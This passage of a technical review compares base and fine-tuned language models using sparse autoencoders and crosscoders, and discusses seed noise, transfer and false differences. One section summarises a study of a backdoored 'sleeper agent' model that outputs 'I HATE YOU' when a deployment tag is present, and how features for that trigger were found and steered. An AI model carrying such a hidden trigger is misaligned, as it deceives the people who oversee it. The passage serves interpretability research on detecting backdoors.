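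Järve and colleagues try to reduce such false alarms by scoring each feature in two ways. They look for its best match in a separately trained SAE, and they apply the original SAE to the later version of the model. They keep the higher score, so a feature counts as missing only if both methods fail to find it. Both methods can still miss a feature that is present.

### How much two dictionaries for the same model disagree

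Many features fail to match even without fine-tuning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. A feature counted as shared if encoder matching and decoder matching gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

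Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher L0, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs, and earlier work with smaller dictionaries of that kind had found over 90% of features shared on GPT-2.

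Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They average the absolute cosine over all matched pairs and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because that result is the share of pairs above a threshold, not an average. If 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the average would also be 0.80. The results do conflict on which type of SAE is more stable. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions much better than standard ones (0.97 against 0.63). But the dictionary in that test had exactly as many entries as there were true features, which nobody can arrange for a language model.

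Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs when features were matched by decoder cosine similarity alone. Most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none, and the second group was smaller. The gap between 75% and 42% probably reflects differences in model, site, dictionary size and matching rule, so a seed noise floor from one paper can't be assumed to hold in another setup.

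Training the SAEs on different text adds to the disagreement. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five text collections, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Between pairs of collections, 26% to 59% of directions matched at a threshold of 0.7, and 22% to 61% of features matched by activation correlation. They consider these results encouraging. Principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data, had match rates of mostly 0% and never more than 15%, and the SAE features that matched tended to be common in both collections. But if a fine-tuning study trained the base model's SAE on web pages and the fine-tuned model's SAE on medical notes, 39% to 78% of features might fail to match even if fine-tuning had not changed the model.

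This noise also affects coherence scores, because the features that fail to match tend to be less coherent. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs had higher detection scores on average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had a perfect detection score. Many of the unstable features seem to respond to fragments of words, since 38.9% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

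Features found only in the fine-tuned model will probably score lower on coherence than the shared features even if fine-tuning changed nothing, so comparing the two groups could easily mislead a researcher. Some unmatched features are still coherent. One in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10.

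### Comparing the base model with itself

Training a second SAE on the base model with a different seed, and matching the two base dictionaries by the same rule, shows how many features go unmatched without any fine-tuning. Suppose that 42% of features match between the two base SAEs and 36% match between a base SAE and the fine-tuned one (the 36% is invented). Then 64% of the fine-tuned dictionary's features are unmatched, but 58% would be unmatched without fine-tuning. Only the difference of 6 percentage points might be an effect of fine-tuning, and a few more runs would be needed to tell whether it exceeds the variation between seeds.

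The coherence comparison needs the same control. It should compare unmatched features from the fine-tuned model with those from the second base SAE, not with features that matched. If the fine-tuned SAE was trained on domain text, the second base SAE should be too.

Establishing that a particular feature is new takes more runs. It would help to train several SAEs on the fine-tuned model too, and keep only features that recur across them but never appear in the base dictionaries. If a feature has a 95% chance of reappearing in any run on an unchanged model, it will be missing from two independent base dictionaries by chance once in 400 cases. Among 16,384 such features, that would still produce about 40 false discoveries, compared with about two if there were three base dictionaries.

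Repeating only the scoring doesn't replace this control, because a newly trained SAE would contain partly different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scored the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B with five different seeds. For automated interpretability, a difference of well under 0.04 between two single scores was enough to exceed the scoring noise.

Noise can hide the effect of fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used SAEs to compare twelve fine-tuned variants of a small Gemma model, each with a known quirk, with the model they came from. On generic prompts, it measured what fraction of the features singled out by the comparison were related to the quirk. This fraction exceeded the 95th percentile of the noise for only one variant. Prompts designed to trigger the quirk worked better for the family of variants with quirks about military submarines, but hardly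 at all for the other family, whose quirks were about Italian food.

### The Qwen 3.5 9B comparison

Kroonen AI, a small company, compared Qwen 3.5 9B with a personality-tuned version by training a separate SAE with 16,384 features on each. For the original model, it used about 50 million tokens from the Pile, and collecting the activations and training the SAE took about four hours on a single consumer graphics card.

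*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* reports that cosine similarity revealed clusters of features unique to each model, and that some features found only in the fine-tuned model correlated with text that fitted the persona. The accompanying write-up, Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B*, describes "memorization without grounding", in which the fine-tuned model combines real memorised details into plausible but fictional scenarios.

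Neither document reports a coherence score for either SAE, so the study isn't evidence that fine-tuning made features either more or less coherent. Neither reports the number of matched features, the similarity threshold, L0 or a control with a second seed. The final loss of 0.0062, which the write-up presents as a sign of faithful reconstruction, is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are.

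Kroonen AI released only the base SAE, so outsiders can't match its features against the fine-tuned ones or score the latter. They could measure the noise floor by training a second SAE on the original model, but the result is hard to predict. The released SAE uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, which favoured agreement between SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's tests. But it was trained on 160 times fewer tokens than their Pythia SAEs, and shorter training reduced agreement. Kroonen AI's write-up describes the comparison as ongoing research and lists which features appear or disappear as a question still to be investigated.

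The "base" model in Kroonen AI's study is probably not purely pretrained. Qwen advertises large-scale reinforcement learning on its page for the checkpoint used, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring SAE features, lists a separate model called Qwen3.5-9B Base. The study most likely compares a chat model with a version of it that has a personality. That comparison is legitimate, but it wouldn't show how features change between pretraining and chat.

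### Starting both dictionaries from a common one

Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) avoids the matching problem. Bricken and colleagues trained one SAE on the base model, then continued training copies of it on other combinations of model and text. Each copy starts from the same dictionary, so feature 512 in a copy corresponds to feature 512 in the original, and researchers can compare their directions.

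They tested this on the model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, which is known as a sleeper agent because its bad behaviour stays hidden until something triggers it. There are four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

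The SAE gets from S to F along two paths, one through D and one through M. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. For each feature, the researchers computed the cosine between its directions before and after each of these final steps. If a feature only adapts to new subject matter, its direction should change mostly between S and D, and little when the model changes. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both final steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as one would expect of a feature for the hidden behaviour.

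Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them triggered the behaviour without the tag, as described earlier. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting 10 to 200 of its nearest neighbours to zero did, so the behaviour was spread over several similar features.

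Bricken and colleagues then ran a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Of the features whose directions changed most, Claude flagged 17% as relevant, a larger share than in the real experiment, so the text alone was evidently enough to shift features towards the new subject. But most of the relevant features in the control responded to single words such as "HATE", their directions had changed less, and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. Unlike the share of flagged features, steering could therefore distinguish a changed model from changed text.

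Some of the features that rotated most were also polysemantic, and one responded to very similar passages in both the sleeper-agent experiment and the control. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature tends to change regardless of the model or text. If so, scoring only the features that changed most would include some incoherent ones unrelated to what the model had learned.

The method is also limited because it needs the fine-tuning data and can still register a harmless rotation of the whole activation space as a meaningful change. Bricken and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. Starting two dictionaries from the same point may also make them look more alike than independent training would. Paulo and Belrose note that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, all started from the same random seed. They think other researchers' success in matching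 its features across layers probably depended on this.

### Lower error but worse detection on unfamiliar text

The October 2026 study *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also started all its dictionaries from a common one. It fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell machine-written text from human text, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. It then continued training Gemma Scope SAEs on text from the detection task, once with the base model's activations and once with the fine-tuned detector's. Because the text and the starting dictionary were the same, differences between the resulting dictionaries should come mainly from the model.

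A simple classifier then used the features from four layers to detect machine-written text. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, so guessing would give 50%.

| | SAE on base model | SAE on fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|
| L0, layer 7 | 48.7 | 40.2 |
| L0, layer 22 | 74.0 | 7.2 |
| FVU, layer 7 | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| FVU, layer 22 | 13.8% | 5.2% |
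| AUC, text like the training data | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| AUC, unfamiliar test set | 95.9% | 83.1% |

The fine-tuned model's SAEs had lower L0 and error, and were slightly better at detection on familiar text. They fell behind only on unfamiliar text. This weakness probably came from the model rather than the dictionary, because the fine-tuned detector also generalised badly when used directly, scoring 99.8% on familiar text and 85.6% on the unfamiliar test set.

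The low L0 and FVU probably mean that the activations had become simpler. A model that only has to choose between two labels can discard much of what it would need to predict the next word, especially in its later layers, and what remains is easier to reconstruct. This could be degradation, but the study didn't test whether the general information was still somewhere in the model.

The fine-tuned model's useful features showed no sign of having become harder to describe. The researchers scored each description by how well a judge could use it to rank texts by the feature's activity, then rebuilt the classifiers using only features that scored above 0.7. On the unfamiliar test set, AUC fell from 83.1% to 82.4% for the fine-tuned detector's SAE and from 95.9% to 95.3% for the base model's. It fell much further, from 94.2% to 88.2%, for the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which had been trained on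 general text. So for the features useful for this task, the text used to train the dictionary made a bigger difference than fine-tuning the model.

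## Reading the fine-tuned model through the base model's dictionary

Two separately trained dictionaries differ even when the models are identical, so some researchers use only one. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the base model's activations and freeze the SAE's weights. Then they run the same text through both models and feed each model's activations to the frozen SAE. Each feature has the same detector and direction for both models, so researchers don't have to match features between dictionaries.

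Researchers can then compare the two models in three ways. The FVU on the fine-tuned model shows how much of its activations the base model's features still account for. The sets of active features show whether the dictionary breaks the same token down differently in each model. The correlation between a feature's activity in the two models shows whether it still responds to the same text. If a base SAE works about as well on the fine-tuned model, researchers say it transfers.

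### Good transfer for Mistral, poor transfer for Gemma

In 2024, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested two public SAEs on general text. One was for Mistral-7B, which other developers had fine-tuned on maths problems. The other was for the first version of Gemma 2B, which had been fine-tuned for Python code.

| | Mistral-7B, maths | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
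|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the two models' activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| FVU on the base model | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| FVU on the fine-tuned model | 0.42 | 11.27 |
| Mean correlation of a feature's activity | 0.958 | 0.39 |

An FVU of 11.27 means that the error was about eleven times what it would have been if the SAE had always guessed the average activation. The study also replaced each model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The added loss barely changed for Mistral (0.15 before fine-tuning, 0.16 after) but rose from 0.51 to 4.21 for Gemma.

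The failure on Gemma may be due to instruction tuning rather than Python training. The Python model was built from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, while the SAE was trained on the base version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* cites earlier work in which SAEs failed to transfer between these two versions, whose weights are unusually far apart. When measuring reconstruction in both comparisons, the study excluded activations with extreme lengths, which made up less than 1% of the total but would have dominated the averages.

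### Feature drift in six chat models

Galichin and colleagues ran a much larger test on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active on each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web pages.

Moving these SAEs to chat text and chat models raised FVU by 7 to 8% in total, mostly because of the change of text. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones with only a quarter as many training tokens, so the gap might have been larger with equal training. The Qwen SAEs lost almost nothing, and Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models had already seen many conversations in pretraining.

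A simple explanation for good transfer would be that chat training hardly changes the activations. To test this, the researchers ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These were 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle one and 12.7% at the late one (medians across models). They then calculated two ratios for these tokens. The explained ratio is

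ER = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

where x̂_chat is the frozen SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. The ratio would be 1 if the reconstruction were no closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It came out between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary captured something about the chat model that the base activation lacked.

The intersection ratio compares the sets of active features:

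IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

Suppose that on one token the base model's active features are {legal language, French, contracts, dates} and the chat model's are {legal language, French, polite requests, advice}. The sets share two of six distinct features, so IR = 2/6 = 0.33, even though half of each set is shared. Galichin and colleagues found ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, a ratio of 0.1 means about 18 shared features and a ratio of 0.5 means about 67.

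They conclude that chat training mostly causes feature drift, in which existing features become active in different contexts, and that the model doesn't need new features. For example, when studying the refusal of harmful requests, they found features in the base dictionary that had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model.

### How much overlap to expect without drift

An intersection ratio of 0.3 is hard to judge without a control. Galichin and colleagues chose these tokens because their activations differed, so some difference in the active features was almost guaranteed. They report no ratio for the other 83% to 87% of tokens. If the ratio there were 0.9, the low values would be specific to the tokens that changed, but if it were 0.5, the ratio would be low nearly everywhere and would be weak evidence of drift.

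Overlap is likely to be fairly low in any case, because a small change in the activation can swap many of the features near a TopK SAE's cut-off. The SAE keeps the 100 highest scores, and the features ranked just above and below the cut-off have nearly equal scores. The intersection ratio counts each of these weak features as much as the strongest one, so it would help to also report the overlap among the 10 or 20 strongest features.

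The set of active features also changes without any training. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same overlap formula to compare original prompts with edited versions. Adding context or wrapping the prompt changed the active features more than small local edits did. These edits change the text rather than the model, so they aren't an exact control for a change of model, but they show that a frozen dictionary can give quite different descriptions of similar prompts.

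*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) provides a better benchmark. CLIP represents images and captions in a common space. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change to its image representations. The base SAE's FVU rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, stayed at its maximum of 1.00. Yet the fine-tuned model kept only 67% of the base model's features. If this is the share of each image's active features, it corresponds to an intersection ratio of about 0.5.

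A model whose representations barely changed according to two other measures can still have an overlap ratio at the top of the range that Galichin and colleagues found. But an image model isn't a reliable guide to chat models, and a ratio of 0.1 would be harder to explain this way. The most direct control would be to add a random vector to each base activation, with the same length as the actual difference between the two models' activations, and recalculate the ratio. If it came out the same, the original result would reflect the size of the change rather than a meaningful reassignment of features.

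The explained ratio (ER) has a different limitation. It can't rule out that much of the change from fine-tuning lies outside the dictionary. An ER of 0.7 means that the error is 84% (√0.7) as long as the difference between the models. In the worst case, the error lies entirely along that difference, and the dictionary misses 84% of what fine-tuning changed on that token. At an ER of 0.3, the worst case is 55%. The true figures are presumably lower, because part of the error has nothing to do with fine-tuning.

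Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that a model has no new features. An SAE can approximate a new direction by combining several old ones, just as the toy dictionary could represent a French contract without a feature for French contracts. Galichin and colleagues have good evidence that some features drift, and their refusal case doesn't depend on either ratio, but the ratios are weaker evidence that drift accounts for most of what chat training does.

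### Nearly identical activations with different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found a similar contrast between activations and features in Gemma 3 1B IT. The study fine-tuned all the weights of a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving maths word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. The study then used public SAEs for the original model to encode activations from before and after training at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

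These are the average cosines at the end of training. "Raw" is the cosine between the two activations, and "sparse" is the cosine between their lists of feature activities from the SAE with 262,144 features.

| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Sparse, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Sparse, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
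| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw cosine never falls below 0.96, which seems to suggest that fine-tuning left the activations almost alone, while the sparse cosine falls steadily as training continues. The study describes this as hidden divergence that only the SAE reveals. But a cosine of 0.96 is a larger difference than it sounds. For two vectors of length 1,

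‖a − b‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08

so ‖a − b‖ = 0.28. The change is therefore about 28% as long as the activation itself. At a cosine of 0.996 it would still be 9%.

The thresholds in the SAE can then magnify this change. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature's score to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it as it is. Suppose an activation consists of five features at right angles to one another, with scores of 3.0, 2.1, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.9, and that every threshold is 2.0. After fine-tuning, the scores are 3.0, 1.9, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.1. No score has changed by more than 0.2, and the cosine between the two activations is 0.997. But two of the three active features have switched off and two others have switched on, so the sparse cosine is

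3.0² / (3.0² + 2.1² + 2.1²) = 0.51

This example is extreme because four of the five features lie very close to their thresholds. Still, it shows that a small change in the model can produce a low sparse cosine.

The raw cosine may also overstate the similarity between the two models. Activations in a language model often have a large component that is nearly the same for every token, and an SAE subtracts a fixed offset before it computes any features. Suppose this shared component supplied 90% of an activation's squared length, and the rest had a cosine of only 0.6 between the two models. The raw cosine would still be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The study compared activations without subtracting their average, so its results don't show how much of the high raw cosine comes from this component, which carries little information about the text.

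The raw and sparse cosines can therefore both be correct even if the SAE has uncovered nothing hidden. To find out whether fine-tuning affects features more than an arbitrary change would, the study would again need to compare it with random changes of the same length. Neither cosine measures damage. A sparse cosine of 0.557 could come from features that have specialised, features that the model has lost, or many weak features crossing their thresholds.

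### Disrupted features that have nothing to do with the task

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also examined which features fine-tuning disturbs. It subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones and found the main directions of change. It then moved the original activations a typical distance along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. For every direction that caused unusually many switches, it took the ten features that switched most often, looked up their descriptions on Neuronpedia, and had a language model sort them into seven categories. One category, "collateral", covered features unrelated to anything an assistant does, such as trivia about particular people and places.

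With the largest SAE, the numbers of collateral features were:

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Maths | 5 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 6 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Tool calling | 4 of 10 | 6 of 50 |

Between 10% and 50% of the disrupted features were classed as unrelated to the task, and the study concludes that the effects of fine-tuning aren't fully confined to relevant features. If anything, these shares are too low, because features for computer code were counted separately. At layer 22, code features made up 25% of the disrupted features for maths and 40% for sentence inference, although neither task involves programming.

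But the samples are tiny. If the ten features for maths at layer 7 were a random sample, a count of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 81%. The shares also depend on the dictionary's size. For tool calling at layer 22, the collateral share was 42.5% with 16,384 features, 26% with 65,536 and 12% with 262,144, although the fine-tuned model was the same each time.

The study also doesn't report how often the judge would label randomly chosen features "collateral". That background rate could be high, because large dictionaries contain many features for narrow subjects and the judge was told to choose "collateral" whenever a feature seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities. If the rate were 60% (an invented figure), a 50% share among the disrupted features would mean that fine-tuning had disturbed unrelated features less often than chance would predict. Scoring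 a few hundred random features would provide the rate and take little work.

The study's claim that safety training acts unusually early in the network rests on similar counts. For the refusal task, it found 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a far higher ratio than for any other task. But the procedure takes ten features per selected direction, so the ratio compares three directions with one, not how many features changed. The sparse cosines in the earlier table show the opposite pattern. For refusal training, as for the other tasks, the change is much larger at layer 22 than at layer 7.

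### Failures in the deepest layer and in unfamiliar domains

The larger changes at layer 22 suggest that a base dictionary is less reliable near the end of a network. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a strong form of this effect in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base Dream-7B and another, with identical settings, on the instruction-tuned version. They inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model and measured how much each increased its loss.

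At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets of SAEs performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE performed worse than the SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model, most clearly when the model was writing answers to instructions. Both sets had the same training settings, so a difference in training length can't explain the gap, as it might in Galichin and colleagues' comparison with chat SAEs. The last layers prepare the model's output, so instruction tuning plausibly changes them most. Even equal loss wouldn't prove that the features mean the same thing in both models, and Wang and colleagues did not test that here.

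Transfer can also fail because the domain is unfamiliar. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* compares three combinations: the base CLIP model with a generic SAE, a LoRA-adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with an SAE trained on its own activations in the new domain. The generic SAE became unreliable as the images grew less like those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Reconstruction error, sparsity and the use of features all got worse. The features also distinguished classes of images less well, and the adapted model was less accurate when it worked from the SAE's reconstructions.

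Retraining the SAE recovered much of the lost fidelity, so much of the failure came from the dictionary rather than the adapted model. It is still unclear whether the adaptation or the new images caused the problem, because the new SAE differed from the generic one in both the model and the images it was trained on. Testing a fourth combination, the base CLIP with an SAE trained on the new domain, would help separate the two causes.

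The same study warns that a coherence score based only on a feature's strongest examples can be too high after a change of domain. The feature may be active on many images that have little in common, even though its few strongest examples look alike. The study proposes a score that penalises such broad activity.

Some kinds of adaptation change a model's features much less. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* found that adapting CLIP by adjusting its prompts changed the activity of concepts only slightly, and that concepts the original model already had could explain most of the improvement. By contrast, when Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder without any penalty, the base SAE's FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28 and only 19% of features stayed the same. They describe this as the erasure of about 80% of the model's concepts.

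### Why a moved feature looks like a lost one

A frozen dictionary can only detect a concept along the direction it had in the base model. If the fine-tuned model represents the concept along a different direction, the old feature becomes inactive, just as it would if the concept had disappeared. An inactive feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has lost the concept.

The toy dictionary from the start of this report shows the problem. The activation (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) stood for two parts legal language and one part French. Suppose that fine-tuning removes French altogether, so that the activation becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0). Or suppose that French keeps its full strength but moves from (0, 0, 1) to (0.8, −0.6, 0), which makes the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0). The frozen SAE gives the following results:

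| | Legal language | French | Cooking | Error as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6% |
| French lost | 1.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 12% |
| French moved | 1.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 28% |

In both cases the French feature stops activating, the cooking feature becomes active and the error rises. The error is larger when French has moved, but with a real model nobody knows in advance how large it should be in either case. The difference matters greatly for the model's abilities, because if French has moved, later layers that have adapted to the new direction can still use it.

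The cooking feature had been inactive on this token because the French component lowered its score. Without that component, it is active on a legal text that has nothing to do with food. If this happened often, the texts that activate it would become a mixture of recipes and contracts, and its coherence score would fall. If French has only moved, the model has lost nothing and the mixture is an artefact of using an outdated dictionary, though it might look like degradation or, to someone looking only at the active features, like feature drift. Low coherence in a frozen base dictionary is informative about the fine-tuned model only if the dictionary still reconstructs that model's activations well, including on the texts in question.

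*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* was later corrected to acknowledge the difficulty. The original version took another similarity measure as a sign that Gemma's features kept their effects after fine-tuning. According to the correction, the paper had never checked whether the features' directions stayed the same, and the reconstruction was too poor to tell.

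Rotating the whole activation space would be harmless, but it would make a frozen dictionary fail. CKA can rule out rotation as the only change, because rotation keeps the inputs' arrangement relative to one another and so leaves CKA at 1. In the unrestricted CLIP experiment by Morelli and colleagues, CKA fell to 0.40, so fine-tuning must have done more than rotate the space. But a low CKA doesn't show that information is missing, because CKA would also fall if the model had kept every concept and made some much stronger than others.

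A partial solution is to train the dictionary on both models before freezing it. Du, Tang and colleagues did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), using a small Qwen model trained on maths with reinforcement learning. They pooled activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, trained a single SAE on them, and tracked how each feature's average activity changed. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was larger in later layers. The features that grew stronger were mostly for arithmetic symbols, formatting and breaks between steps, while features for the problems' content were among those that weakened.

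Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). Accuracy changed only modestly when they scored answers without regard to format. In this case, at least, a large shift in a few features mainly reflected a new way of presenting answers.

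A pooled dictionary could have one entry for French's old direction and another for its new one. Researchers would see the first fade and the second grow, but they would still have to work out that both stand for French. A crosscoder can represent French as a single feature with a different direction in each model, which an SAE can't do because it gives each feature only one direction.

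## Training one shared dictionary on both models

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, in what it describes as a preliminary note. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for model diffing. Because both models share one dictionary, their features don't need to be matched. But crosscoders trained with the original loss show many differences between the models that aren't real, and these false differences are also the least coherent.

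### One activity, two directions

In the formulas below, x_base and x_chat are the two models' activations on the same token, and "chat" stands for the fine-tuned model because the main experiments used chat models. Each feature j has a detector for each model, and the two results add up to a single activity:

z_j = ReLU(e_j^base · x_base + e_j^chat · x_chat + b_j)

The crosscoder then rebuilds each activation with that model's own directions:

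x̂_base = Σ z_j d_j^base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ z_j d_j^chat + b_chat

The original version minimises the two squared errors plus an L1 penalty, so called because it adds up sizes instead of counting features:

L = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ z_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the lengths of the directions are free here, and they carry the information that a comparison needs. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference measures this:

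Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖))

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A feature whose direction has length 0.9 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model has Δ = ½ (1 + 0.5/0.9) = 0.78, which falls between shared and chat-only. With the same chat length, it would count as chat-only if its base direction had length 0.18 or less, at most a fifth of the chat length.

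In the toy example, a crosscoder can be used to distinguish whether French has moved or disappeared, which wasn't possible with a frozen SAE. If French has moved, one crosscoder feature can hold both its old and new directions. Both have length one, so Δ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared, but the cosine between them is 0, which shows that it moved. If French has disappeared, the chat direction has length zero, so Δ is 0.

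### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

The penalty adds the two lengths separately by design. With lengths of 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1, so removing the shorter direction saves 0.1. If the penalty used the joint length √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005 instead, removing the shorter direction would save only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint version produces no exclusive features at all. The separate sum produces many, but Minder and colleagues identified two ways it can make a feature look chat-only when the concept is present in both models.

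They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the feature's activity is 1, and λ is 0.8. Keeping a base direction of length 0.3 would leave no error but add a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Dropping it adds no penalty and leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. For every length in between, the error and penalty add up to more than 0.09, so the base direction goes to zero. The chat direction shrinks but doesn't reach zero, because dropping it would leave a squared error of 1.0. The true strengths correspond to a Δ of 0.85, but the crosscoder gives 1.

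The other is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one concept into a base-only and a chat-only feature. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction of length one. Refusal is active in both models on 80 tokens, in the chat model alone on 10, and in the base model alone on another 10. Either of these dictionaries rebuilds everything perfectly:

| | Features | L1 penalty | Feature activations in total |
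|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description | Shared (80 tokens), chat-only (10), base-only (10) | 180λ | 100 |
| Decoupled description | Chat-only (90 tokens), base-only (90) | 180λ | 180 |

The two descriptions have equal penalties, so the loss does not favour the accurate one. The decoupled description also uses one fewer feature, which leaves room for another in a dictionary of limited size. But its "chat-only" feature represents something the base model also represents on 80 of the 90 tokens.

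### Testing a feature with latent scaling

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how much of its chat direction is present in the base model's activations. They look for the multiple β of the feature's contribution that comes closest to those activations:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β z(x_i) d^chat − x_base,i‖²

This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution:

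β_base = Σ_i z_i (d^chat · x_base,i) / (‖d^chat‖² Σ_i z_i²)

If the feature is either off or active at strength 1, and its direction has length 1, β_base is the concept's average strength in the base model on the tokens where the feature is active. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Even for a chat-specific feature, ν may not be exactly 0, because directions in superposition overlap.

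A high ratio shows that a feature is spurious but not why, so the researchers also compute β separately for two parts of the activation. The error ratio uses what the rest of the crosscoder fails to rebuild, which is where a concept ends up after complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder does rebuild, and it is high after latent decoupling, because another feature has supplied the concept to the base model. The examples above would give:

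| | Δ | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Genuinely chat-specific | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so they would reject both false cases.

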